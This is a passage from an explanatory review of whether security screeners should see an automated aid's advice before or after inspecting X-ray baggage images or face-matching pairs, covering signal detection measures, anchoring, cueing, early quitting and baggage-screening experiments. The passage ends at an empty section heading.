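# Should a security screener decide before or after seeing the machine's advice?

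## What does a screener decide, and when can the machine's advice arrive?

Security screening is the inspection of belongings, people or places for things that should not be there, such as a knife in a cabin bag, a traveller with someone else's passport, or a military vehicle under trees. Much of this work is looking at images. The person who looks, here called the screener, makes the final decision but often works with an aid, meaning software that analyses the same image and gives advice. Whoever designs the work has to choose whether the advice appears before the image, with it, or after the screener has formed a view. Researchers have seldom compared these timings directly in security tasks, so much of the evidence comes from studies that used only one timing, or from other fields such as medicine.

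### One inspection, from image to decision

At an airport checkpoint, an X-ray machine scans each tray and displays an image on the screener's monitor. Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues (2019) explain in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* that the image's colours stand for materials. Orange marks low atomic numbers, including most explosives but also food and fabric. Blue marks metal, including guns and knives but also many harmless things, and green often marks whatever falls between. Most objects are partly transparent to X-rays, so where objects overlap, the colour reflects an average of their materials. A metal object lying over an organic one may therefore show up as green, which screeners can generally treat as less threatening.

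The screener then searches the image. Colour draws the eyes towards the orange, blue and black regions, and the screener examines one candidate after another, working out where each object ends and comparing it with prohibited items learned in training. After recognising something or stopping the search, the screener either clears the tray or rejects it. A screener who has found nothing can still reject the tray if too many objects overlap to be sure that the bag is harmless. Rejection usually leads to a search by hand, often with a test for traces of explosive. Inspecting the image takes around six seconds according to Donnelly and colleagues, and *Traditional Visual Search vs. X-Ray Image Inspection in Students and Professionals* gives an average of three to five seconds when passenger flow is high. Airports are now moving to computed-tomography scanners, which let the screener rotate the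 image and zoom into it, as Godwin, Liversedge and colleagues describe in *Time on Task Effects During Interactive Visual Search*. The screener still has to either clear the tray or reject it.

An inspection can fail in the search, when the screener never looks at the weapon, or in the decision, when the screener looks at it but doesn't recognise it. Researchers can distinguish the two by tracking eye movements. The difference matters for the timing of advice because a mark on the image can guide the first search only if it is visible during that search. If it appears later, it can only prompt a second look.

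Identity checks involve almost no searching. An officer compares the photograph on a document with the face of the person carrying it and decides "match" or "mismatch". Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) give border controls and supermarket tills as settings for this task in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*. Both faces are in full view from the start, so the difficulty is in judging whether they match. A mismatch is the equivalent of a target, so a miss lets an impostor through and a false alarm delays an honest traveller.

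An analyst looking for vehicles in an aerial or satellite image, by contrast, may face a very large scene with many targets or none, and much of the effort goes into finding candidates. There is usually no passenger waiting. Advice for wide searches often shows the analyst where to look. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* gives an example from a neighbouring field, military searches for undersea threats, where the software highlights regions likely to contain a target.

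### What an aid can show

The simplest advice is a yes/no verdict, which can be a line of text or a frame around the whole bag. Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019) used a frame in one version of the aid they tested in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*. A red border and the word "Target" meant the software had detected a gun or knife somewhere in the image, and the participant still had to find it.

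A graded warning also shows how strong the software's evidence is. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, built a yes/no form and a graded form for a simulated subway checkpoint where 30 of every 100 images contained a forbidden item. With an aid that was right 90% of the time, the yes/no form was set to give "Danger" on 34 images in 100, of which 7 were harmless. The graded form split the same 34 alarms into 27 "Danger" messages, 3 of them on harmless bags, and 7 "Warning" messages, 4 of them on harmless bags. The software detected the same amount in both forms, but the graded form let the screener see which alarms were less reliable. Zhou compared forms of advice, not the order of advice and decision, and had only 18 participants. In face matching, the grade can be a number. Kokje and colleagues converted the software's measure of distance between two faces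 into a similarity percentage and told participants that anything above 60% counted as a match.

The aid can also place a cue on the image, typically a red rectangle around the suspicious object. Airport explosives detection works this way. Liechty (2019) separates aids that help a screener gather information from aids that support the decision itself. A rectangle does some of both, since it gives a location and a verdict. Chavaillaz and colleagues programmed their aid to make two kinds of error: false alarms on harmless bags, and miscues, in which the bag did contain a weapon but the rectangle surrounded something else. A screener who looks only inside the rectangle of a miscue may conclude that the alarm was false and clear a bag that contains a weapon.

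When software decides about an image instead of advising a screener, there is no human decision to place before or after the advice. In one of Zhou's conditions, for example, the software hid every image it had classed as "Safe", and participants inspected only the rest.

### Five arrangements

With advice-first:

1. The software analyses the image, which the screener cannot yet see.
2. The verdict appears.
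3. The image appears and the screener searches it, already knowing the verdict.
4. The screener clears or rejects.

With concurrent advice:

1. The image and the verdict appear together.
2. The screener searches with the verdict in view.
3. The screener clears or rejects.

With inspect-first:

1. The image appears alone.
2. The screener searches it and, in some versions, records a provisional decision.
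3. The verdict appears, whether or not it agrees with the screener.
4. The screener looks again if necessary and makes the final decision.

With on-demand advice:

1. The image appears alone.
2. The screener searches it, then either decides at once or asks for the verdict.
3. If the screener has asked, the verdict appears beside the image.
4. The screener who asked now makes the final decision.

With advice on disagreement:

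1. The image appears alone.
2. The screener searches it and records a provisional decision.
3. The software compares that decision with its own verdict. If they agree, the decision stands and the inspection is over.
4. If they differ, the verdict appears.
5. The screener keeps the provisional decision or changes it.

Under the last arrangement, no advice appears when the screener and the software make the same mistake, so nothing prompts the screener to look again.

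Some set-ups do not fit under a single heading. Chavaillaz and colleagues let participants switch the aid on, off or to another level whenever an image was showing, and each new image opened at the level last used. Participants who left the aid on received concurrent advice, while those who kept it off and switched it on for a hard bag received something closer to on-demand advice.

### Timing and commitment

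These arrangements differ in when the advice arrives and in whether the screener has already recorded a provisional decision. Early advice might pull the screener's judgement towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring, and delaying the advice might prevent that. But a screener who has already pressed "clear" has also committed to an answer, which could separately affect the final decision.

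If an experimenter switches from concurrent advice to having screeners inspect the image and record a decision first, and accuracy rises, the cause could be the later timing of the advice, the act of committing to a decision, or the second look at the image. Separating these explanations requires another condition in which screeners inspect first but record no decision until they have seen the advice.

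Kokje and colleagues' face-matching experiments compared orders directly, and they show how the two factors mix in practice. In one experiment, 80 people saw half of the face pairs with concurrent advice and half with on-demand advice, where they could call up the verdict with a keypress. Nobody recorded a provisional decision, so commitment played no part, but people also saw less advice in the on-demand condition because they asked for it on only about a quarter of those trials. Another experiment, with 86 people in the analysis, compared concurrent advice with advice on disagreement. In the disagreement condition, the advice came later, participants committed themselves before seeing it, and it appeared only on selected trials. A designer can use the difference between these conditions to judge the combined effect of the three changes, but can't attribute it to any one of them.

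Baggage research offers even less evidence. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2022) is one of the few studies that varied when the machine's verdict appeared relative to the X-ray image. Its three experiments also varied how certain people were of the target and how often it occurred.

### Right and wrong advice

Whatever the order, each piece of advice is right or wrong, and the screener accepts or rejects it.

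| | Screener accepts | Screener rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Right advice accepted | Right advice rejected (under-reliance) |
| **Advice is wrong** | Wrong advice accepted (over-reliance) | Wrong advice rejected |

Over-reliance and under-reliance can each take two forms, with very different consequences. If the screener accepts the aid's "no target" for a bag that holds a knife, the knife gets through. If the screener accepts an alarm on a harmless bag, a passenger waits while someone opens it. With under-reliance, rejecting a correct alarm lets a threat through, while rejecting a correct "no target" leads to a needless search. A study that reports only one figure for over-reliance doesn't show whether screeners missed threats or searched harmless bags.

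"Accepts" is also ambiguous. With concurrent advice, a screener whose answer matches the verdict may have followed it or may have reached the same answer alone, and the data look the same either way. If the screener records a provisional decision before seeing the advice, the researcher can distinguish the two cases and calculate the switch rate, which is the share of disagreements in which the screener changes the provisional decision to match the aid. However, recording the decision may itself change how people treat the advice.

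### Measuring detection

A screener can catch more weapons simply by rejecting more bags, so counting right answers is a poor measure of detection. Researchers therefore start from both the hit rate H (the share of target images called "target") and the false-alarm rate F (the share of harmless images called "target").

Signal detection theory offers a way to separate skill from leaning. It treats each image as producing some amount of evidence for a target. Target images produce more on average, but the two spreads overlap, and the screener says "target" whenever the evidence passes a threshold, the criterion. If both spreads are bell-shaped and equally wide, then

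d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the averages of the two spreads. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, give a sense of the scale: 0 is chance and 5 is close to perfect. The criterion, c, is negative for someone who leans towards "target" and positive for someone who needs a lot of convincing.

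We can calculate d′ and c for software in the same way. In *Effects of Age on Utilization and Perceived Reliability*, McCarley, Wiegmann and colleagues (2003) gave some participants a luggage-screening aid with a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.25. Since z(0.90) is 1.282 and z(0.25) is −0.674, d′ = 1.282 + 0.674, or about 1.96, and c = −½(1.282 − 0.674), or about −0.30. The aid separates targets from harmless bags fairly well and is biased towards raising the alarm.

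### When targets are rare

Prevalence is the share of images that contain a target, and at a checkpoint it is low. If that aid checks 10,000 bags, 100 of which contain a threat, it flags 90 of the threats and misses 10. It also flags 2,475 of the 9,900 harmless bags, so only about 1 alarm in 28 is correct. Its overall accuracy is about 75%, compared with 99% for a screener who cleared every bag without looking.

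That screener is a caricature, but a less extreme case shows the same problem. Give one imaginary screener the aid's hit and false-alarm rates and make another much more cautious:

| | Leans towards "target" | Leans towards "clear" |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| d′ | 1.96 | 2.05 |
| c | −0.30 | +1.03 |
| Accuracy when half of images hold a target | 82.5% | 74.0% |
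| Accuracy when 1% of images hold a target | 75.2% | 97.5% |
| Threats missed out of 100 | 10 | 50 |

At 1% prevalence, the screener who misses half of the threats has far higher overall accuracy. At 50% prevalence, the other screener has the higher accuracy, although neither person has changed. Experiments often use 50% prevalence. Chavaillaz and colleagues put a weapon in half of their images, and half of Kokje and colleagues' face pairs were mismatches.

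Rarity also changes how people search. In a simulated baggage task, cutting target prevalence from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, and trained radiologists and security officers show the effect too. Donnelly and colleagues say that when targets are rare, people look at fewer objects, take longer to reach the target and more often fail to recognise it when they look at it. They add that checkpoints are a milder case than some laboratory versions, because screeners also look for banned items that are not weapons and the machines project fictitious threats into real bags (on 4% of images in one published study).

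The two screeners in the table have nearly the same d′, which suggests equal skill. For X-ray images that is probably wrong. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, asked 31 professional screeners to inspect the same kind of bags once normally and once with a greater readiness to reject. Their d′ fell when they became readier to reject, which a pure measure of skill should not do. A likely reason is that some prohibited items are much harder to see than others, so the evidence from target images is more spread out than the formula assumes. Sterchi and colleagues recommend always reporting a corrected measure beside d′:

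dₐ = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s·z(F)]

with s, the ratio of the narrower spread to the wider one, set at 0.5. On this measure the first screener in the table scores 2.05 and the second 1.30. The correction matters for any comparison of orders, since an arrangement that only makes screeners readier to reject could look, on d′ alone, as if it had made them worse at seeing.

Overall accuracy can also hide over-reliance, because wrong advice is rare too. Kokje and colleagues' software was right on 92.5% of face pairs, so 3 verdicts in a block of 40 were wrong. A participant who accepted all three would score only 7.5 percentage points lower overall than one who rejected all three, if they did equally well on the other 37.

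## Why might the order matter?

The order would make no difference to a screener who combined evidence perfectly. A worked example shows why, and where real screeners could depart from this ideal.

### The ideal screener

Suppose 2% of bags contain a target, and the aid has a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.25, like the luggage aid that McCarley and colleagues used. An alarm is then 0.90 ÷ 0.25 = 3.6 times as likely for a bag with a target as for a harmless one. Suppose also that the screener notices something in the image, perhaps a dark shape with a straight edge, that is ten times as likely to appear when the bag contains a target. Statisticians call these two multiples likelihood ratios. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, each one multiplies the odds of a target:

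odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio

At 2% prevalence, the starting odds are 2 to 98, or 0.0204. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a probability.

| | Advice-first | Inspect-first |
|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 2% | 2% |
| After one piece of evidence | 0.0204 × 3.6 = 0.073, or about 7% | 0.0204 × 10 = 0.204, or about 17% |
| After both | 0.073 × 10 = 0.73, or about 42% | 0.204 × 3.6 = 0.73, or about 42% |

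The example assumes that the aid and the screener make mistakes independently. If the same clutter tends to fool both, the alarm adds less to what the screener has already seen, and the correct figure is below 42%. The figure is still the same in both orders, because the chance of getting this alarm together with this image doesn't depend on which the screener saw first.

The example leaves out the search. It assumes the screener has already seen the dark shape, whereas a real screener has to find it and may look harder on some bags than on others. With this aid, the probability of a target is about 7% after an alarm but only 0.3% after "no target". A screener who knows this and has a queue waiting might reasonably spend longer on the flagged bags. So the order can affect the outcome by changing what the screener finds or how much weight the screener gives to it.

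Psychologists call the tendency to lean too heavily on a machine's advice automation bias. Reviews such as *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divide the resulting mistakes into commission errors, where people follow wrong advice despite evidence against it, and omission errors, where people fail to act because the machine did not prompt them. A screener who accepts a false alarm makes a commission error, and one who accepts a wrong "no target" makes an omission error. The term describes a result that several mechanisms could produce, and changing the order of advice and inspection would probably counteract some of them but not others.

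### Anchoring on the verdict

If the first piece of information acts as an anchor, later information shifts the judgement too little. A screener who first sees "no target", for instance, would start from the idea that the bag is harmless and give too little weight to a suspicious shape.

Suppose the screener otherwise follows the ideal calculation but gives whatever comes second only half the weight it should have. In Bayes' rule, this means taking the square root of the likelihood ratio, so a ratio of 10 becomes about 3.2. The half is an invented figure, chosen to show the direction of the effect. The aid and the prevalence are the same as before, and a harmless-looking image is ten times as likely when there is no target. The table gives the screener's final probability of a target when the verdict and the image conflict.

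| | Ideal screener | Advice-first, image at half weight | Inspect-first, advice at half weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No target", but the image looks suspicious | 2.6% | 0.9% | 6.9% |
| "Target", but the image looks harmless | 0.7% | 2.3% | 0.4% |

If both screeners reject any bag they judge to have more than a 2% chance of containing a threat, the advice-first screener follows the aid both times, clearing the suspicious bag and rejecting the harmless-looking one. The inspect-first screener follows the image both times and makes the ideal decisions, because the image is the better guide in this example. With a more accurate aid or a less informative image, the inspect-first screener would make the mistakes. Anchoring therefore predicts more over-reliance and less under-reliance on the aid when the advice comes first, and the reverse when the screener looks first. The prediction is less certain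 for concurrent advice, since a screener can read the verdict before or after looking at the bag.

Most of the evidence for anchoring comes from tasks with numerical answers. A typical study gives some people a high reference value and others a low one, then compares their estimates, as *Trusting the AI rather than the expert?* does for sports-related assessments. Anchoring is harder to detect in screening decisions because a yes/no answer doesn't show whether advice shifted someone's judgment without changing their answer. Kokje and colleagues, for example, say that confidence ratings in their face-matching experiments might suggest weaker anchoring with advice on disagreement, but that they can't confirm this because they recorded confidence in only one of the two conditions.

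Another indirect clue comes from a criminal justice experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, in which people predicted whether defendants would reoffend, then saw a computer program's prediction and answered again. They changed their answers in only a minority of cases. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* suggests that the late arrival of the advice may have been a critical reason, but the participants had also learned that the program was right only 68% of the time. Because everyone answered before seeing the advice, the experiment can't separate the two explanations. The idea that screeners anchor on a verdict during a bag search is still an inference from other kinds of judgement.

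### A cue draws the eyes

A cue on the image affects where people look, and here the evidence does come from image search, though mostly with simplified images. People often miss things because they don't look in the right place. In lung cancer screening, readers never look directly at roughly a third of the chest nodules they miss, according to *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful* (Drew and Williams, 2017). A cue could help by directing people to places they would have skipped, or by making them better at recognising what they look at. Eye-tracking data in *Errors in visual search*, from a task where people look for a letter T among Ls on a noisy background, suggest that cues help mainly by directing where people look.

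Liechty (2019), in *The Effect of Differing Degrees of Automation and Reliability*, separated guidance of this kind from a verdict. Thirty people looked for a knife in simulated X-ray images of luggage, once without help and once with each of two aids. The location aid was a yellow circle, which surrounded the knife in 90% of the images that contained one. It also appeared at random places on harmless images, so its presence did not indicate whether there was a knife. The decision aid was a coloured frame around the whole image, red for "stop" and green for "pass", and was also right 90% of the time. Each image stayed on the screen for 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000 or 3,000 milliseconds, with the advice shown throughout. The advice was always concurrent, so the study did not compare different orders.

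Varying the exposure allowed Liechty to fit a curve to each person's sensitivity:

d′ = A × [1 − e^(−(t − I)/R)] for exposures t longer than I

I is the exposure at which performance first rises above chance, R describes how gradually it climbs after that, and A is the ceiling it would reach with unlimited time. If a cue made people process the image faster, I + R should shrink, but it didn't for either aid. Instead, the ceiling rose from an average of 2.39 without help to 2.62 with the decision aid and 2.98 with the location aid, although only the difference between the location aid and no aid had substantial statistical support. Both aids raised measured sensitivity, and neither gave a noticeably larger benefit at one exposure than at another. The circle seems to have led people to knives they would otherwise have overlooked even with more time.

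Another 30 people did the same task with aids that were right only 60% of the time. The benefits disappeared, but sensitivity did not fall clearly below the unaided level, which suggests that people largely ignored the advice. This counts against any version of anchoring in which merely seeing a verdict pulls people's judgement towards it. Liechty thinks it helped that the bag stayed in view, so that people could check the advice against it. In an earlier luggage experiment by Wiegmann and colleagues, a text verdict appeared only after the image had gone, and the verdict did not seem to help. Liechty calls for a direct comparison between showing the image and advice together and showing them one after the other.

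A good cue can make people stop looking elsewhere. Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024) measured this in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, with 163 people who searched for a T among Ls on a background resembling breast tissue. A third of the images contained a T. One group saw no cues. The other two groups saw a red circle on every image with a T and on half of the images without one. The circle marked the T on 75% of the images that had one in the reliable-cue group, and on 25% in the unreliable-cue group.

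| | No cues | Unreliable cues | Reliable cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found, all images | 63% | 67% | 78% |
| Targets found when the circle marked the target | – | 84% | 89% |
| Targets found when the circle marked something else | – | 62% | 42% |

Reliable cues improved detection overall, but when the circle was in the wrong place, people found far fewer targets than they would have with no circle. A misplaced circle did not cause this drop in the unreliable-cue group, though people in that group still found targets faster when the circle marked them. So both groups looked at the cue, but they differed in how thoroughly they searched afterwards.

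This mechanism predicts that cues visible from the start will cause more over-reliance, specifically more missed targets after a miscue. It also predicts that they will cause less under-reliance, because a screener is unlikely to reject a correct alarm after looking straight at the knife. A cue that appears after the first search can't divert that search. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, made this argument for mammograms and tested it by comparing the two orders. Untrained participants missed fewer cancers when the cues came after a first response than when they appeared with the image. But participants who saw the cues later also recorded an answer first and got a second look at the image, so the improvement may not be due to attention alone.

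### Ending the search early

A screener can stop searching after finding a weapon. In a harmless bag there is nothing to find, so the screener has to decide when to give up, and a machine verdict of "no target" gives them a reason to stop sooner. A correct verdict saves time and makes a needless rejection less likely, but a wrong one may lead the screener to stop before reaching the weapon, which is the most dangerous kind of over-reliance. Having the screener inspect the bag before seeing the verdict would remove this effect from the initial search.

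The closest look at this in baggage screening comes from Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, who recorded how much of each bag people inspected. Their analysis covers 45 novices looking for guns and knives in greyscale X-ray images, half of which contained one. In the aided part of the session:

1. A green dot for "no target" or a red dot for "target" appeared for half a second.
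2. A cross replaced it for a second and a half.
3. The whole bag appeared for a fifth of a second, then turned grey.
4. Participants searched it through a small window, about a sixteenth of the image's area, which they moved with the mouse. The verdict returned with the bag, as a coloured frame and a written label.

The arrangement began as advice-first and continued with the verdict in view. Rieger and colleagues compared it with unaided search, not with another order.

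People uncovered less of the image of a harmless bag when they had the aid. They uncovered more of a harmless bag than of a bag with a weapon, by 22 percentage points without the aid and 18 with it. They also took longer to respond to harmless bags, by 2.8 seconds without the aid and 2.3 with it. One participant uncovered nothing on the harmless bags in the aided part, and so decided from only the aid's verdict and the opening glimpse.

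That looks like early stopping after "no target", but the analysis doesn't quite establish it. Rieger and colleagues grouped the results by whether the bag contained a weapon, not by which verdict the participant had seen. In each block of 60 images, the aid raised a false alarm on 8 of the 30 harmless bags, so the figures for harmless bags mix both verdicts. "No target" is still the likelier cause, because the aid gave that verdict on the other 22.

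People were slightly less accurate with the aid (86.3%) than without it (88.3%). The reported averages imply that the hit rate was about 90% in both cases, while the false-alarm rate rose from about 13% to about 17% with the aid. The corrected sensitivity measure, dₐ, did not change reliably, but the criterion moved from −0.10 to −0.20, which means people became more inclined to answer "target". The aid therefore hurt accuracy because people accepted some of its many false alarms. They still rejected many of them, since the aid alone flagged 27% of harmless bags and people using it flagged only about 17%. The aid was also weak for this task, as it was right on 85% of images and people working alone were right on 88.3%.

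The shorter searches did not measurably increase the number of missed weapons, but the experiment was unlikely to detect an increase. The aid missed one weapon in each block, near the end, so each participant saw only two wrong "no target" verdicts.

The letter-search experiment shows early stopping more clearly, though in response to a different signal. When there was no T and the circle marked an L, people with reliable cues gave up after 3.3 seconds on average, compared with about 4.5 seconds for the other two groups. Stopping sooner was partly sensible, because they had less reason to continue. Under the design, a wrongly placed circle meant a 20% chance of a T elsewhere in the reliable-cue group and a 43% chance in the unreliable-cue group. But people with reliable cues also missed more Ts.

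### Less effort overall

A screener might also put in less effort because an aid is there. Unlike stopping early in response to a particular verdict, this could weaken the search before any verdict appears. It would increase both forms of over-reliance, because a screener who has barely looked at the bag has little basis for rejecting a wrong alarm or a wrong "no target".

Delaying the advice may not prevent this, and could even encourage it. Kunar describes an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people examined medical images before computer cues appeared. On that first look, they covered less of the image than people who were not going to get cues. Du-Crow and colleagues compare the expected advice to a safety net, because people assume the machine will catch whatever they miss on the first look. If the same happens in baggage screening, an inspect-first screener would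 make a provisional decision after a poorer search than someone working alone would do. Some of those decisions would be wrong, and the final result would depend on whether the screener changed them when the aid was right.

A second hint comes from the letter search, where people in the reliable-cue group also gave up sooner on images that had no circle, after 3.5 seconds compared with 4.4 seconds for the group that never saw cues. They may have been making less effort in general, or they may have been responding to the missing circle, which amounted to a "no target" verdict because images without a circle never contained a T in this experiment. They do not seem to have worked out that rule, though, since on average they estimated that about 18% of the images without a circle contained a T.

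Time pressure may also lead people to rely on the machine. Rieger and colleagues tested this by giving some people 5 seconds for each bag and others 10. The shorter limit reduced accuracy from 90.4% to 83.7% and made people search less of the harmless bags, but it did not make them depend more on the aid. Earlier experiments with much stricter limits had found greater dependence, so the effect may require more time pressure than a 5-second limit creates, or a better aid. Overall, some evidence, most directly from studies of medical images, suggests that people search images with less effort when they have an aid, but nobody has shown in a security task that this effort depends on when the advice appears.

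### Attachment to one's own judgement

The mechanisms so far mostly favour looking before the advice arrives, but attachment to one's own answer is a reason against it. A screener who has pressed "clear" may defend that decision against a correct alarm, so recording a provisional decision would reduce over-reliance on the advice but increase under-reliance.

*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, an experiment with trainee teachers, offers a more flattering explanation of the same behaviour. It proposes that people who have worked out an answer and a reason for it have something to compare the advice with, which helps them notice when the advice is bad. The paper also allows that people may be committed to their initial answer, and the experiment did not measure which was at work. The two explanations make different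 predictions about good advice. Commitment alone would make people keep their initial answers whether right or wrong, while being able to compare the advice with their own reasoning should help them keep right answers and abandon wrong ones.

The face-matching results fit the second pattern better. When participants in the experiment by Kokje and colleagues received advice on disagreement, they kept a correct first decision 84% of the time and a wrong one 41% of the time. They were evidently doing more than defending their first decision, but they still often rejected advice that would have corrected a mistake.

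Research on advice more generally has found that people give too little weight to other opinions. The usual measure compares a person's first estimate A, the recommendation R and the revised estimate B:

weight of advice = (B − A) / (R − A)

On a measure of how much people use advice, someone who ignores it scores 0 and someone who adopts it completely scores 1. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier studies typically found an average of about 0.3. In the paper's own experiment, 89 people estimated the proportions of blue and orange in a display of moving dots. After each estimate they saw a machine's recommendation, estimated again and then learned the true answer. The machine was very accurate at first, became less accurate than the participants in the middle of the experiment, and then recovered.

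| | Accurate machine | Inaccurate machine | Accurate again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of first estimate | 3.06 | 2.91 | 2.75 |
| Average error of machine | 0.75 | 5.00 | 0.75 |
| Average error of revised estimate | 1.58 | 2.75 | 1.79 |
| Weight of advice | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.46 |

In the first phase, people gave the advice more weight than the usual 0.3. This roughly halved their error, but copying the machine's answers would have halved the remaining error. They relied on the machine too little, even though they could see how accurate it was after every answer. After it performed badly, they did not fully trust it again. Their revised estimates were worse in the last phase than in the first, although their unaided estimates had improved.

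The title's "simple averaging" refers to giving the machine's advice the same weight however far it is from one's own estimate. Love and colleagues fitted a model of this strategy to every participant, along with two models in which people doubt either the machine or themselves more when the estimates are far apart. The constant-weight model fitted best for 63 of the 89 people in the first phase and 50 in the last, but for only 36 in both. It was the most common strategy, though many people did not use it consistently.

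In this experiment, people always recorded their own estimate before seeing the machine's recommendation. The results therefore can't show whether recording an estimate caused people to discount the machine, or whether they would have trusted their own eyes more in either order.

Screeners can also average their own suspicion with the aid's when the only possible answers are "clear" and "reject", but the decision changes only if the average crosses the criterion for rejecting. A screener who always gives the aid the same weight would therefore change their decision when unsure and keep it when confident. The data would look the same if the screener trusted the aid on some bags and ignored it on others, unless the experimenters also asked how sure the screener was of each provisional decision.

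## What have baggage-screening experiments found?

The few baggage experiments that varied whether the aid's advice came before or after the X-ray image found little difference. In the more recent ones, people also made poor use of a good aid, which makes that finding less reassuring.

### Verdict before the image, or after it

McCarley and colleagues made the earliest of these comparisons in 2003, using the luggage aid with a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.25. They tested 45 younger and 45 older adults. Some worked without the aid, and the others received its recommendation either before or after the image. The order had little effect in either age group.

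The older group's result is hard to interpret because the aid improved sensitivity only for the younger adults. Both groups thought the aid was about equally reliable, but the older adults seem to have used it too little. If people gain almost nothing from advice, its timing can't change the gain much. The evidence on whether advice should come before or after the decision therefore comes mainly from the younger adults, only some of whom had the aid.

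Accuracy can also stay the same while reliance changes. At 50% prevalence, this aid would be right on 82.5% of images. Suppose a screener is right equally often without the aid. Over many images, each would be right in half of their disagreements, so the screener could follow the aid in all of them or none and still be right 82.5% of the time. An experiment on whether order affects reliance therefore has to measure reliance directly.

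*Age and automation interact to influence performance of a simulated luggage screening task* (Wiegmann, McCarley and colleagues, 2006), a journal article by the same four researchers, covers the same question. Bartlett and McCarley cite it as evidence that people depend on an aid to a similar degree whether they see the advice or the image first. But the four researchers' two papers may report some of the same data, so they shouldn't be counted as independent findings.

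The aid in *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* was much better, with 93% accuracy. It gave a written yes/no verdict on whether a coloured X-ray image contained a knife, and participants worked both with and without it. Performance was similar across the three experiments, although they differed in timing, certainty about the target and prevalence. This counts against a large effect of timing, but it is weaker evidence than a comparison in which only the timing changes, because any other changes made at the same time could have hidden a modest benefit.

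These comparisons concern when the verdict appears. They don't isolate the effect of recording a provisional decision.

### What good use of an aid would look like

The 2022 baggage experiments compared people's performance with benchmarks that Bartlett and McCarley had used in a simpler task. Each benchmark predicts how well a person and the aid would perform together under a particular rule for combining their judgements, based on the hit and false-alarm rates of the person working alone and of the aid.

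Suppose half of the bags contain a knife. A screener with a d′ of 1.5 and no bias towards either answer has a hit rate of 0.773 and a false-alarm rate of 0.227. The aid is right on 93% of bags with a knife and 93% of bags without one, which gives it a d′ of about 2.95. Suppose also that the screener and the aid make their mistakes independently.

Under half-deference, the screener follows the aid in half of all disagreements, as if tossing a coin. The combined hit rate is then the average of the two separate hit rates, and the same goes for false alarms:

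H = ½(0.773 + 0.930) = 0.852

F = ½(0.227 + 0.070) = 0.148

These rates give a d′ of about 2.1. The pair does better than the screener alone but much worse than the aid alone.

A better rule is to shift the criterion according to the verdict. After "target", the odds of a knife are 93 to 7, or about 13 to 1. A screener trying to make as few mistakes as possible should then reject the bag unless its appearance is more than 13 times as likely for a harmless bag as for one with a knife. After "no target", the screener should clear the bag unless the evidence for a knife is equally strong. In the usual notation, the likelihood ratio needed to say "target" after a verdict v is

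β = [1 − p(target | v)] / p(target | v)

With a d′ of only 1.5, this screener rarely has such strong evidence. After a "target" verdict, the rule leads the screener to reject 99.3% of the bags that do contain a knife and 83.5% of the harmless ones. After "no target", those figures fall to 16.5% and 0.7%. Weighting them by how often the aid gives each verdict produces

H = 0.93 × 0.993 + 0.07 × 0.165 = 0.935

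F = 0.07 × 0.835 + 0.93 × 0.007 = 0.065

and a d′ of about 3.0.

The screener could do better still if the aid showed how strong its evidence was. The best possible combination gives each source a weight in proportion to its sensitivity, and the combined sensitivity is

d′ = √(1.5² + 2.95²) ≈ 3.3

The table adds three other rules. Probability matching means following the aid in 93% of disagreements because it is right 93% of the time.

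| Rule | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the aid | 77.3% | 22.7% | 1.50 |
| Half-deference | 85.2% | 14.8% | 2.09 |
| Reject if either suspects a knife | 98.4% | 28.1% | 2.73 |
| Probability matching | 91.9% | 8.1% | 2.80 |
| Always copy the aid | 93.0% | 7.0% | 2.95 |
| Best criterion shift | 93.5% | 6.5% | 3.03 |
| Best weighting of graded evidence | 95.1% | 4.9% | 3.31 |

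When the aid gives a yes/no verdict, even the best rule is only half a percentage point more accurate than copying the aid, because the screener is much less sensitive than the aid. Half-deference is almost eight points less accurate than copying. Rejecting a bag if either the screener or the aid flags a knife has the same overall accuracy as half-deference in this example. A checkpoint might prefer this rule because it misses fewer than 2 knives in 100 instead of about 15, though it causes far more needless searches.

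In 100 bags, the screener and the aid would disagree on about 26, and the aid would be right on 21 of those. A screener who deferred at random in half of these disagreements would make, on average, between 10 and 11 mistakes by rejecting right advice and fewer than 3 by accepting wrong advice. On one or two other bags, both would be wrong. With this aid and this screener, under-reliance causes many more mistakes than over-reliance, so an arrangement that made the screener more sceptical of every verdict would increase the total.

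The criterion-shift model assumes that the screener sees the aid's verdict, adjusts their criterion and then judges the image. But a screener who sees the image first can make the same adjustment afterwards, provided they remember how suspicious it looked. If they remember only whether they pressed "clear" or "reject", the best they can do is copy the aid, which is half a percentage point less accurate. In this example, accuracy depends far more on how often the screener defers, so any large effect of order would have to come mainly from a change in deference.

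### How people used their aids

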